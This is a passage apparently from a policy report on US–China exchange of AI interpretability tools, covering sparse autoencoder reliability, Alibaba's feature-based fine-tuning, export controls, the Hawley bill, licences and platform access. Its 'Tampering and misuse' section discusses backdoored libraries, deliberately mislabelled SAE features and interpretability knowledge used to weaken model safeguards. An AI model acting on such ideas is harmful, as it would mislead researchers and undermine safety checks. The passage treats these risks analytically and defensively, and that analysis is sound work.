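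The large activations also affect which features seem important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-2 with different random starting weights. They ranked each feature by how much worse the model's predictions became without it. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one SAE had no close match in another. A researcher who used those features to explain the model might have been describing a chance result of the SAE's training.

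Their remedy is to remove the main direction before training and add it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the rest of the activation by 33.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, where the problem was worst, and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested.

Google's and Alibaba's suites are probably less affected than these examples. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the main direction was about 2.1 times the overall error, rather than hundreds of times. The Qwen team discarded extremely large activations before training its suite, which should reduce the problem. Still, two researchers in Chicago found a weakness in a method that companies in both countries use, and published code to correct it.

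### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint work on AI safety. Could it advance AI capabilities in general, including dangerous ones? Could it help the rival more than oneself? Could it expose sensitive information? Could it give someone an opening to cause harm?

The paper applies these questions to shared protocols, shared infrastructure (citing nnsight as an example), and verification. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it.

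| Risk | Protocols | Verification | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI in general | Very low, because they record existing knowledge | Low for most topics | Possible, because many tools have several uses, but perhaps minimal |
| Helping a rival more | Minimal | Avoidable for many topics | Possible, but partners would probably notice |
| Exposing sensitive information | Avoidable by choosing other topics | Possible, for example when inspectors visit a data centre | Possible for national systems, unlikely for general testing software |
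| Openings for harm | No direct opening, though countries may bend standards in their own favour | Hidden flaws that let a country cheat | Misuse of computers and tampering with software |

Bucknall and colleagues therefore rate verification, like protocols, as an easier area for cooperation than infrastructure. But they don't advise against sharing infrastructure, which could help researchers in different countries build on each other's work.

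Their ratings only partly apply to downloadable tools. They expect a country to notice if a rival uses shared infrastructure to get ahead, because both would be working on the same system, but outsiders can't see what a company does with a library or an SAE suite on its own computers. However, a team that publishes a library avoids some of the risks of joint work, because it doesn't have to let strangers into its buildings or networks.

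### How Alibaba used features to reduce language mixing

The Qwen team's training experiments directly test whether interpretability research also improves AI products. One set addressed language mixing, as when a Qwen3 model continued an English answer in Chinese. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) developed the method used in these experiments at Alibaba and described it in *SASFT*. *Qwen-Scope* presents it as one use of SAEs in training.

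Deng and colleagues used the contrastive method to find features specific to one language, then examined answers that had unexpectedly switched to Chinese. The encoder's score for the Chinese feature rose over the tokens before the switch. When they subtracted the feature's direction just before the first Chinese token, the model switched less often. Subtracting an English feature made little difference.

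This kind of steering has to run every time the model writes an answer, and changes large enough to work can damage other abilities. The team therefore used the features during fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The total loss is

L = L_text + λ · L_language

L_text is the usual loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the example answer. L_language is a penalty for unwanted language features, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. To discourage Chinese, the team calculates the penalty on training text in all other languages:

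L_language = average over activations x of Σ_s max(0, f_s(x) − α)

Here s runs over the Chinese features, f_s(x) is the encoder's score for feature s before the SAE sets any scores to zero, and α is the feature's average score in the language of the text. Suppose a Chinese feature averages −1 in English text. If its score on an English token is 2, the penalty is 2 − (−1) = 3, which adds 0.3 to the loss when λ = 0.1. If its score is −2, the penalty is zero. Training adjusts the model to keep these scores low, and the finished model runs without the SAE.

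The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the unwanted language after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the penalty. All results come from the larger training sets, with 210,000 examples.

| Model | Chinese | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 → 0.66 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.43 → 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.22 | 3.45 → 0.73 |
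| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 → 0.41 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.81 → 0.13 |

The SAE method helped in every case, but Deng and colleagues achieved part of the same effect with a simpler method that needs no SAE, directly penalising the probability of tokens in the unwanted language. For Chinese, this simpler method reduced the rate from 0.81% to 0.53% on the smaller Qwen model and from 0.96% to 0.70% on the larger one. The SAE method was much better on the smaller model but only slightly better on the larger one, where it cut the rate to 0.66%.

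The effects on general ability were mixed. With a smaller training set, the SAE method raised Qwen3-1.7B's MMLU score by 0.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered its multilingual maths score by 2.1. Qwen3-8B gained 2.4 points on a coding test but lost 2.1 on MMLU and 2.9 on a common-sense test. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but "mixed" is a more accurate description than the Qwen team's claim that the method maintained or slightly improved performance.

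### Safety examples and endless repetition

The Qwen team also used SAEs to decide which safety examples to train on. It listed safety-related features and looked for those that the existing examples rarely or never activated. Language models then wrote new examples from the features' descriptions, and the team kept only those that activated the intended feature. The new examples covered 99.74% of the listed features.

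The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 existing safety examples and 4,000 new ones, along with general training data. When the new examples were chosen by feature, the model's safety accuracy was 77.75%, compared with 72.00% when the same number of safety-related examples were written without reference to features. Training on 120,000 existing examples and no new ones gave 78.75%, so the method nearly matched that score with only 8,000 safety examples.

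But the higher score did not come from resisting more attacks. The accuracy is the average of two numbers, the share of harmful requests the model resisted and the share of harmless requests it answered:

| Added examples | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without features | 80.0% | 64.0% | 72.00% |
| Chosen by feature | 76.0% | 79.5% | 77.75% |

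The model trained on feature-based examples refused far fewer harmless requests but complied with slightly more harmful ones. Most users would probably find it more helpful. Someone mainly concerned about misuse might prefer the other model, despite its lower average.

The team's third use of features in training dealt with answers that repeat the same text endlessly. Such answers are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model few chances to learn to avoid them.

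The team first tried steering the model towards better answers, but this could not make it reason correctly and sometimes made its writing less natural. Producing bad answers was easier. For each question, the team let the model write several answers normally and steered it towards repetition in one extra answer. The repetitive answer gave the model a clear example of what to avoid, and it didn't matter if that answer was also unnatural.

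The team could not use the language-mixing penalty for endless repetition because the features for it were also active when the model repeated something for a good reason, such as listing the choices in a multiple-choice question. Penalising those features directly might have stopped the useful repetition too.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, using about 10,000 prompts not used in training. In all three models, repetition fell faster and much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores on a multilingual maths test rose too. The 30-billion-parameter model went from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores for following instructions fell by 0.7 points in the largest model and by about 2 points in the two smaller ones.

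### Did the training methods help one side more?

These results show that interpretability tools can improve a commercial model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety research could make a system more suitable for release, and a chatbot that seldom mixes languages or gets stuck is a better product. But the faults were narrow, and fixing them didn't make the models better at everything. The maths gain after the repetition training is the best sign of a wider benefit, though the model may simply have finished more of its answers.

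Foreign work contributed to all three uses. Alibaba's SAEs use OpenAI's Top-k design and its remedy for dead features. Deng and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope for the language experiments on Google's and Meta's models, so they did not have to train SAEs for those models. They trained their own for Qwen3.

The safety experiment relied most on American material. The existing safety examples came from WildJailbreak, a dataset whose creators include the Allen Institute for AI, and the general training data came from Stanford's Alpaca. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the prompts, and GPT-3.5 generated most of the answers. The team got very similar results when Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated both, so the method didn't depend on a particular model. Only the datasets and the SAE research count as openly shared, because OpenAI and Google sell access to their models.

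It is hard to say how much Alibaba would have lost without this help. The company has plenty of computing power and skilled researchers, and it could probably have designed a similar SAE itself. It could also have removed some of the language mixing without any interpretability research, as the simpler penalty on tokens shows.

The evidence is better on whether the method gives Alibaba an advantage over American companies. For Chinese, the penalty reduced language mixing by 47% in Google's Gemma 2 9B and 31% in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Deng and colleagues published their code, so Google could use the method too. Alibaba may still benefit more in practice because it developed the method and knows how its own models were trained, but this is a guess. Any claim that Google has already copied the method is also a guess.

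So far, there is stronger evidence that sharing has slightly improved AI in general than that it has given China an advantage. This evidence comes from small and medium-sized models, and interpretability may contribute more to training in the future. American companies could also be using shared methods on their closed models without saying so, which would make American gains look smaller than they are.

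### What the tools reveal

Bucknall and colleagues are also concerned about sensitive information on technology other than AI. To estimate the danger of AI cyberattacks, for example, researchers might have to share details about weaknesses in their country's computer networks. Most of the interpretability work described here doesn't require sharing such details, because it uses public text and models that anyone can already download.

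An SAE suite reveals some things about its model, but anyone with the weights could learn much the same by training another SAE. Alibaba's suite might also contain hints about the in-house text used for training, since features reflect patterns in that text. No result described here shows that anyone has extracted company secrets this way.

Companies limit their exposure by choosing what to publish. Anthropic described its emotion experiments on Claude in detail without releasing Claude's weights. Withholding the weights protects the company but makes its claims harder to check. Hollowell found that none of eight recent papers on emotions in language models had reproduced Anthropic's full method. Releasing the stories used in the experiments would have removed one source of doubt without letting anyone run Claude.

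Hosted tools carry a different risk because they send what users type to someone else's server. Running a private copy of Neuronpedia avoids this.

### Tampering and misuse

A dishonest contributor could also hide something harmful in shared infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues mention the possibility of backdoors but don't describe one in an interpretability library or SAE suite. They suggest developing verification software in public and paying people who find flaws in it, which could also work for interpretability libraries.

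Tampered code would be more dangerous than tampered numbers, because a library can do almost anything its user's account can, including reading private files. Files in some older Python formats can also run commands when opened, while newer formats for model weights contain only data. A team can reduce the danger by using the newer formats and testing unfamiliar code on an isolated computer.

Someone could mislead researchers by publishing an SAE with an important feature missing or falsely labeled, even if the file contains only numbers. Training another SAE and finding a feature that the published one lacks would be poor evidence of tampering, because SAEs differ so much even without it. In the five models where Delisle and Tan found the greatest differences, only 47% to 63% of all the features in one SAE had a close match in another trained on the same data.

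Lin's team found wrong outputs in other libraries, so ordinary mistakes are a proven problem, while deliberate tampering remains a possibility. Comparing results from independent libraries would help catch both, and open code makes this easier.

Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people weaken its safeguards. The Qwen team acknowledges that interpretability research does not yet offer enough protection against misuse. It forbids using *Qwen-Scope* to interfere with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes or to produce harmful content, and says violators automatically lose permission to use it. But the team has no practical way to see what someone does with a downloaded copy, and neither do the developers of American suites. The main proposals for preventing such misuse involve restricting releases.

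### Weighing the gains against the costs

Some benefits of open research don't depend on exchange between the US and China. Hollowell's replication would have been possible without any contribution from China, because it used an American model, stories by another American model and a library that an American maintains. But Chinese contributions were necessary for the comparison of Qwen and Llama, the discovery of Qwen's unusually large activations, and the attention units that OpenMOSS added to circuit tracing.

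The same test applies to the losses. Alibaba's language-mixing method probably drew more on published papers than on downloadable software, since the team trained its own SAEs for Qwen. If Americans had withheld their software libraries, Alibaba could still have used the Top-k design. To prevent this kind of transfer, American companies would have to stop publishing their methods, which would also keep American universities from using them.

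Withholding tools would also affect small teams more than large ones. Alibaba can pay engineers to rewrite a library and can train SAEs on every layer of seven models, but a student or small university group often can't, whether in Shanghai or Chicago. Students and small university groups are also the most likely to check a company's claims without having a product to sell.

The record so far may be a poor guide to the future. If features become a standard way to train models, a shared suite could help a rival much more than it does today, and nobody could take it back. This concern is reasonable, especially since Alibaba has already moved from studying features to training with them. But tools good enough to give a rival a large advantage would probably also be much better at finding dangerous behaviour, so the benefits of sharing them could grow too.

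Rivals also have a reason to share safety methods because AI developed in one country can cause harm in another, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. American companies and researchers already use Alibaba's Qwen models widely, so a fault in Qwen could affect them too. If shared tools helped Alibaba find a dangerous flaw before release, both countries would benefit.

That benefit is still hypothetical. The experiments described here produced better tests for SAEs, partial replications and fewer faults in chatbot answers, but they did not measure whether a shared interpretability tool had prevented a serious accident or given either country a strategic advantage.

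## Laws, licences and platforms that could stop the exchange

Researchers can reuse each other's interpretability tools without an agreement, but they rely on permissions that others could withdraw. American law has to allow people to publish software and weights, Chinese companies have to be free to release models, and users in each country have to be able to download copies of the other's files.

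### Published software under US export rules

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control exports of software and technology as well as goods. The regulations do not apply to unclassified software or technology that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Posting a file on a website that anyone can visit counts as publishing it. OpenMOSS can therefore download TransformerLens without the tool's developers applying for a licence or knowing about the download.

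The same rule covers some material that isn't public yet. An American researcher may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author, a journal's reviewers or the organisers of an open conference if the researcher intends it to become public once accepted. A separate exemption, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), covers results that researchers intend to publish, but not controlled technology they give a foreign partner to do the research.

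Software that nobody plans to publish gets no such exemption. If Anthropic wanted to send Fudan its internal training code privately, it would first have to check whether the controls covered the code or the recipient. It might not need a licence, since a lot of ordinary software doesn't. But publishing a tool is legally simpler than sending it privately to a laboratory in Shanghai, which may be one reason reuse is much more common than direct collaboration.

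Working together also involves more checks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes how universities may ask academics to check whether foreign partners are on sanctions lists and whether their research topic is on the Commerce Control List. The Entity List names organisations that need special permission to receive many American exports. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change during trade talks with China. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), it was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless the talks delayed it again. None of this affects downloads of published tools, because they fall outside the Export Administration Regulations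 (EAR).

### What became of the rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS planned to refuse most applications, with easier terms for 18 partners such as Japan and Britain.

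BIS excluded open weights. It knew of no open model trained with that much computation, and it believed the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. One benefit it listed was that small independent groups could study whether models are safe and trustworthy, which is much of what interpretability researchers do. But BIS called this its judgment "for now" and planned to keep watching the risks.

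The exemption would also have loosened the control on closed models. A company would not have needed a licence to export a closed model weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. If a Chinese company had published a stronger open model, American companies could have exported more of their closed models without a licence.

Interpretability tools were far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training SAEs for every layer of Qwen3.5-27B would use roughly 1/77,000 of that. People could also have trained an open model further, with up to 2 × 10²⁵ extra operations, without bringing it under the control. Anthropic's NLAs, which are retrained copies of open models, would have been well within that limit.

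Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, and that the law on congressional review applied to the decision not to enforce it. BIS removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

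The US government can still use export controls against particular models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The controls did not extend to Anthropic's circuit-tracing library or its NLAs for open models, which are already public.

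A similar move against open weights looks unlikely under the current administration. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A later administration could change the exemption for published material, but in practice this would affect only new releases, because Chinese teams would still have their copies of TransformerLens, SAELens and Gemma Scope and could maintain the software themselves.

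### Controls on computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts computing power instead of weights. Chinese companies have been able to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 processors.

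A typical interpretability project needs far less than the limit. For example, Anthropic trained its NLA for Gemma 3 27B on 16 H100s. But the limit is aggregate, so a small Chinese company could lose access because a larger one rents chips in the same data centre. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Chinese researchers could still use Chinese-made chips, and OpenMOSS's library already runs on Huawei's Ascend processors. But an American partner would have to be careful about joining in, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could itself violate export controls, according to Miller Chevalier.

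### The bill to separate American and Chinese AI research

Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill for a much broader ban in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's low-cost model sent American technology shares down. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, even one with no military connection. The bill counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. It would also ban imports and exports of AI technology between the two countries.

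The table applies the bill's wording to the kinds of exchange described in earlier sections.

| Activity | Effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| An American writes a paper like *NeuronScope* with a Chinese university | Banned as joint research |
| An American lab downloads new Qwen weights from China | Apparently banned as an import |
| An American team sends SAEs directly to OpenMOSS | Banned as an export and a transfer of research |
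| An American team posts SAEs on a public website | Unclear |
| An American team studies a Qwen model it already has | Not mentioned |

The bill leaves the legal status of public posting unclear because it lacks the EAR's exemption for published material. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write regulations and might add such an exemption. Without one, a developer in San Francisco who put a new version of a library online could not be sure whether a download in Shanghai counted as an illegal export.

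The research ban in Senator Hawley's bill covers universities and individuals as well as companies, although his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* mentions only companies in its summary of the ban. A university could be fined up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose their federal grants and be barred from new federal assistance for five years. The bill also adds the offence to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, which can lead to deportation. That would be a serious threat in a field where many researchers in the US come from China.

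The ban would also apply to some work in Europe, because the bill treats companies under American control as American. Google DeepMind's researchers in London would probably have to stop working with Chinese laboratories, while an independent developer in Amsterdam could continue.

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill could hold back American innovation and weaken the technical lead it is supposed to protect. In interpretability, for example, American researchers would lose access to new Qwen models and OpenMOSS's attention units, while Chinese teams could keep using the American libraries they had already copied.

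The bill has made no visible progress since it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still listed it as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though a senator could then reintroduce it.

### Conferences and sanctioned institutions

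The EAR let researchers submit papers to open conferences, but American organisers must also follow sanctions law and have sometimes applied it too broadly. In 2019 the IEEE, a US engineering association, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

In March 2026, NeurIPS's new handbook pointed authors to a search tool covering a wide range of US government lists, which implied that researchers at many Chinese companies could not submit papers. After Chinese scientific organisations objected, NeurIPS apologised and limited the restriction to the Treasury Department's main sanctions list, which is much shorter.

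An excluded team could still post its paper and code online, where most interpretability researchers would find them anyway. But it would lose the reviews and the chance to meet other researchers, and such direct contact is already the rarest part of the exchange.

### What Beijing might restrict

China could also cut off the supply of models. *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (The News International, 2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the talks to Chinese concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. *US-China AI rivalry,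 part 2* (Li, 2026) lists training data and chip designs as other things China could restrict.

Improvements in Chinese models have made this a harder choice for the government. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought the rules might soon change because models like Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were catching up with the world's best.

In a speech on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, therefore warns against reading the speech as a final decision. In Webster's view, the government wants both open source and control, and had not decided by mid-August how to balance them.

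The effect on interpretability researchers would depend heavily on which models Beijing restricted. Most of the experiments described in earlier sections used models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest models. If Beijing restricted only the most advanced models, researchers abroad could continue most of this work, but the gap between the models they study and the ones that worry people most would grow. If it restricted all new weights, American teams would still have every Qwen and DeepSeek model published so far. The reported talks concerned models and the technology behind them, with no mention of interpretability papers or libraries.

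### What the licences allow

A licence is a copyright owner's permission to use something, and some are much easier to lose than others.

| Licence | Examples | Main conditions | Can the owner end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | SAELens, Neuronpedia, EasyEdit | Keep the copyright and licence notice | It has no clause for this |
| Apache 2.0 | Llama Scope, Qwen3 | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Only the patent permission, if the user sues over patents |
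| Llama 3.1 licence | Llama-3.1-8B | Follow Meta's use policy and display "Built with Llama" on products | Yes, if the user breaks the terms |
| Gemma terms | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | Follow Google's use policy and pass the restrictions on with every copy | Yes, if the user breaks the terms |

Decode could put a stricter licence on the next version of SAELens, but the MIT licence would still cover the older versions. Meta and Google have more legal power. If they end a user's licence for a breach, the user has to delete the model. In practice, this mainly affects people who publish their work or sell products, because private use is hard to detect.

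None of the four licences excludes Chinese users, but the Llama licence requires separate permission for companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. That could affect a company like Tencent, which owns WeChat, but not a university group.

A model's licence terms also apply abroad. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, but its smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is still subject to Meta's licence conditions because DeepSeek built it from a Llama model. It is less clear whether an SAE trained on a model's activations counts as a modified version of the model. If a licence became a problem, researchers could switch to a model with a less restrictive one, but they would need new SAEs for it. Switching to an American model has become easier because Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

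### Blocked websites and local copies

Users in mainland China lost direct access to Hugging Face in 2023. Many now use a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country, or an unofficial mirror site that passes on the same files. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website that stores most of these libraries' code, has generally remained available, although connections can be slow or fail.

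China also has its own versions of these websites. Alibaba's ModelScope offers Qwen models and many foreign ones. Gitee and GitCode host code, including copies of projects from GitHub. In 2024 some developers complained that GitCode had copied their projects without asking. Most open-source licences allow such copying, but a copy can fall behind the original, and errors reported there may never reach the people who could fix them.

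Software is easy to preserve. Git, the program that most developers use to manage code, normally copies a project's whole history along with the current files. If GitHub closed Chinese accounts, a team in Hangzhou with a full copy of TransformerLens could continue from the latest version. Model weights are much larger, but one copy in China is enough to make more. Users can check that a copy is genuine by comparing its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the one published by the original developer.

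Neuronpedia would be harder to replace. It is unclear how reliably people in mainland China can open the site. OpenMOSS has pages on it, but a team can submit its SAEs without being able to browse the results easily. A Chinese group with a private copy could use Qwen or DeepSeek instead of Claude or Gemini to write new labels. But links to features on the American site would no longer work for everyone, and improvements to labels on one site would not reach the other. The same applies to hosted computing such as NDIF, which already requires an American affiliation or partner.

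### When companies stop releasing weights

A company can stop releasing weights without any government telling it to. OpenAI published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. Six months later, Lambert wrote a post on the return of American open weights.

Companies can also withhold only part of a model family. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3-Max, the largest Qwen3 model. It also withheld the base version of Qwen3 32B, which limited Lu and colleagues' study of the Assistant Axis. Alibaba is probably more likely to keep withholding some models than to stop releasing weights completely, because open models bring it users and attention while its best models earn money.

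Alibaba banned its employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, starting 10 July 2026, The News International reports. The ban doesn't stop them from downloading Anthropic's open interpretability library, but they may have to adapt such libraries to new models without Claude.

If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, American researchers could turn to new models from Google, OpenAI or Meta. If the American companies stopped, Chinese researchers would have Qwen and DeepSeek. Either way, researchers could compare the two countries' models only up to the last open versions. Those versions would still be useful for some time. Delisle and Tan's 2026 work on sparse autoencoders, for example, partly relied on GPT-2. But GPT-2 doesn't reason before it answers, so studying it can't show how modern models do this.
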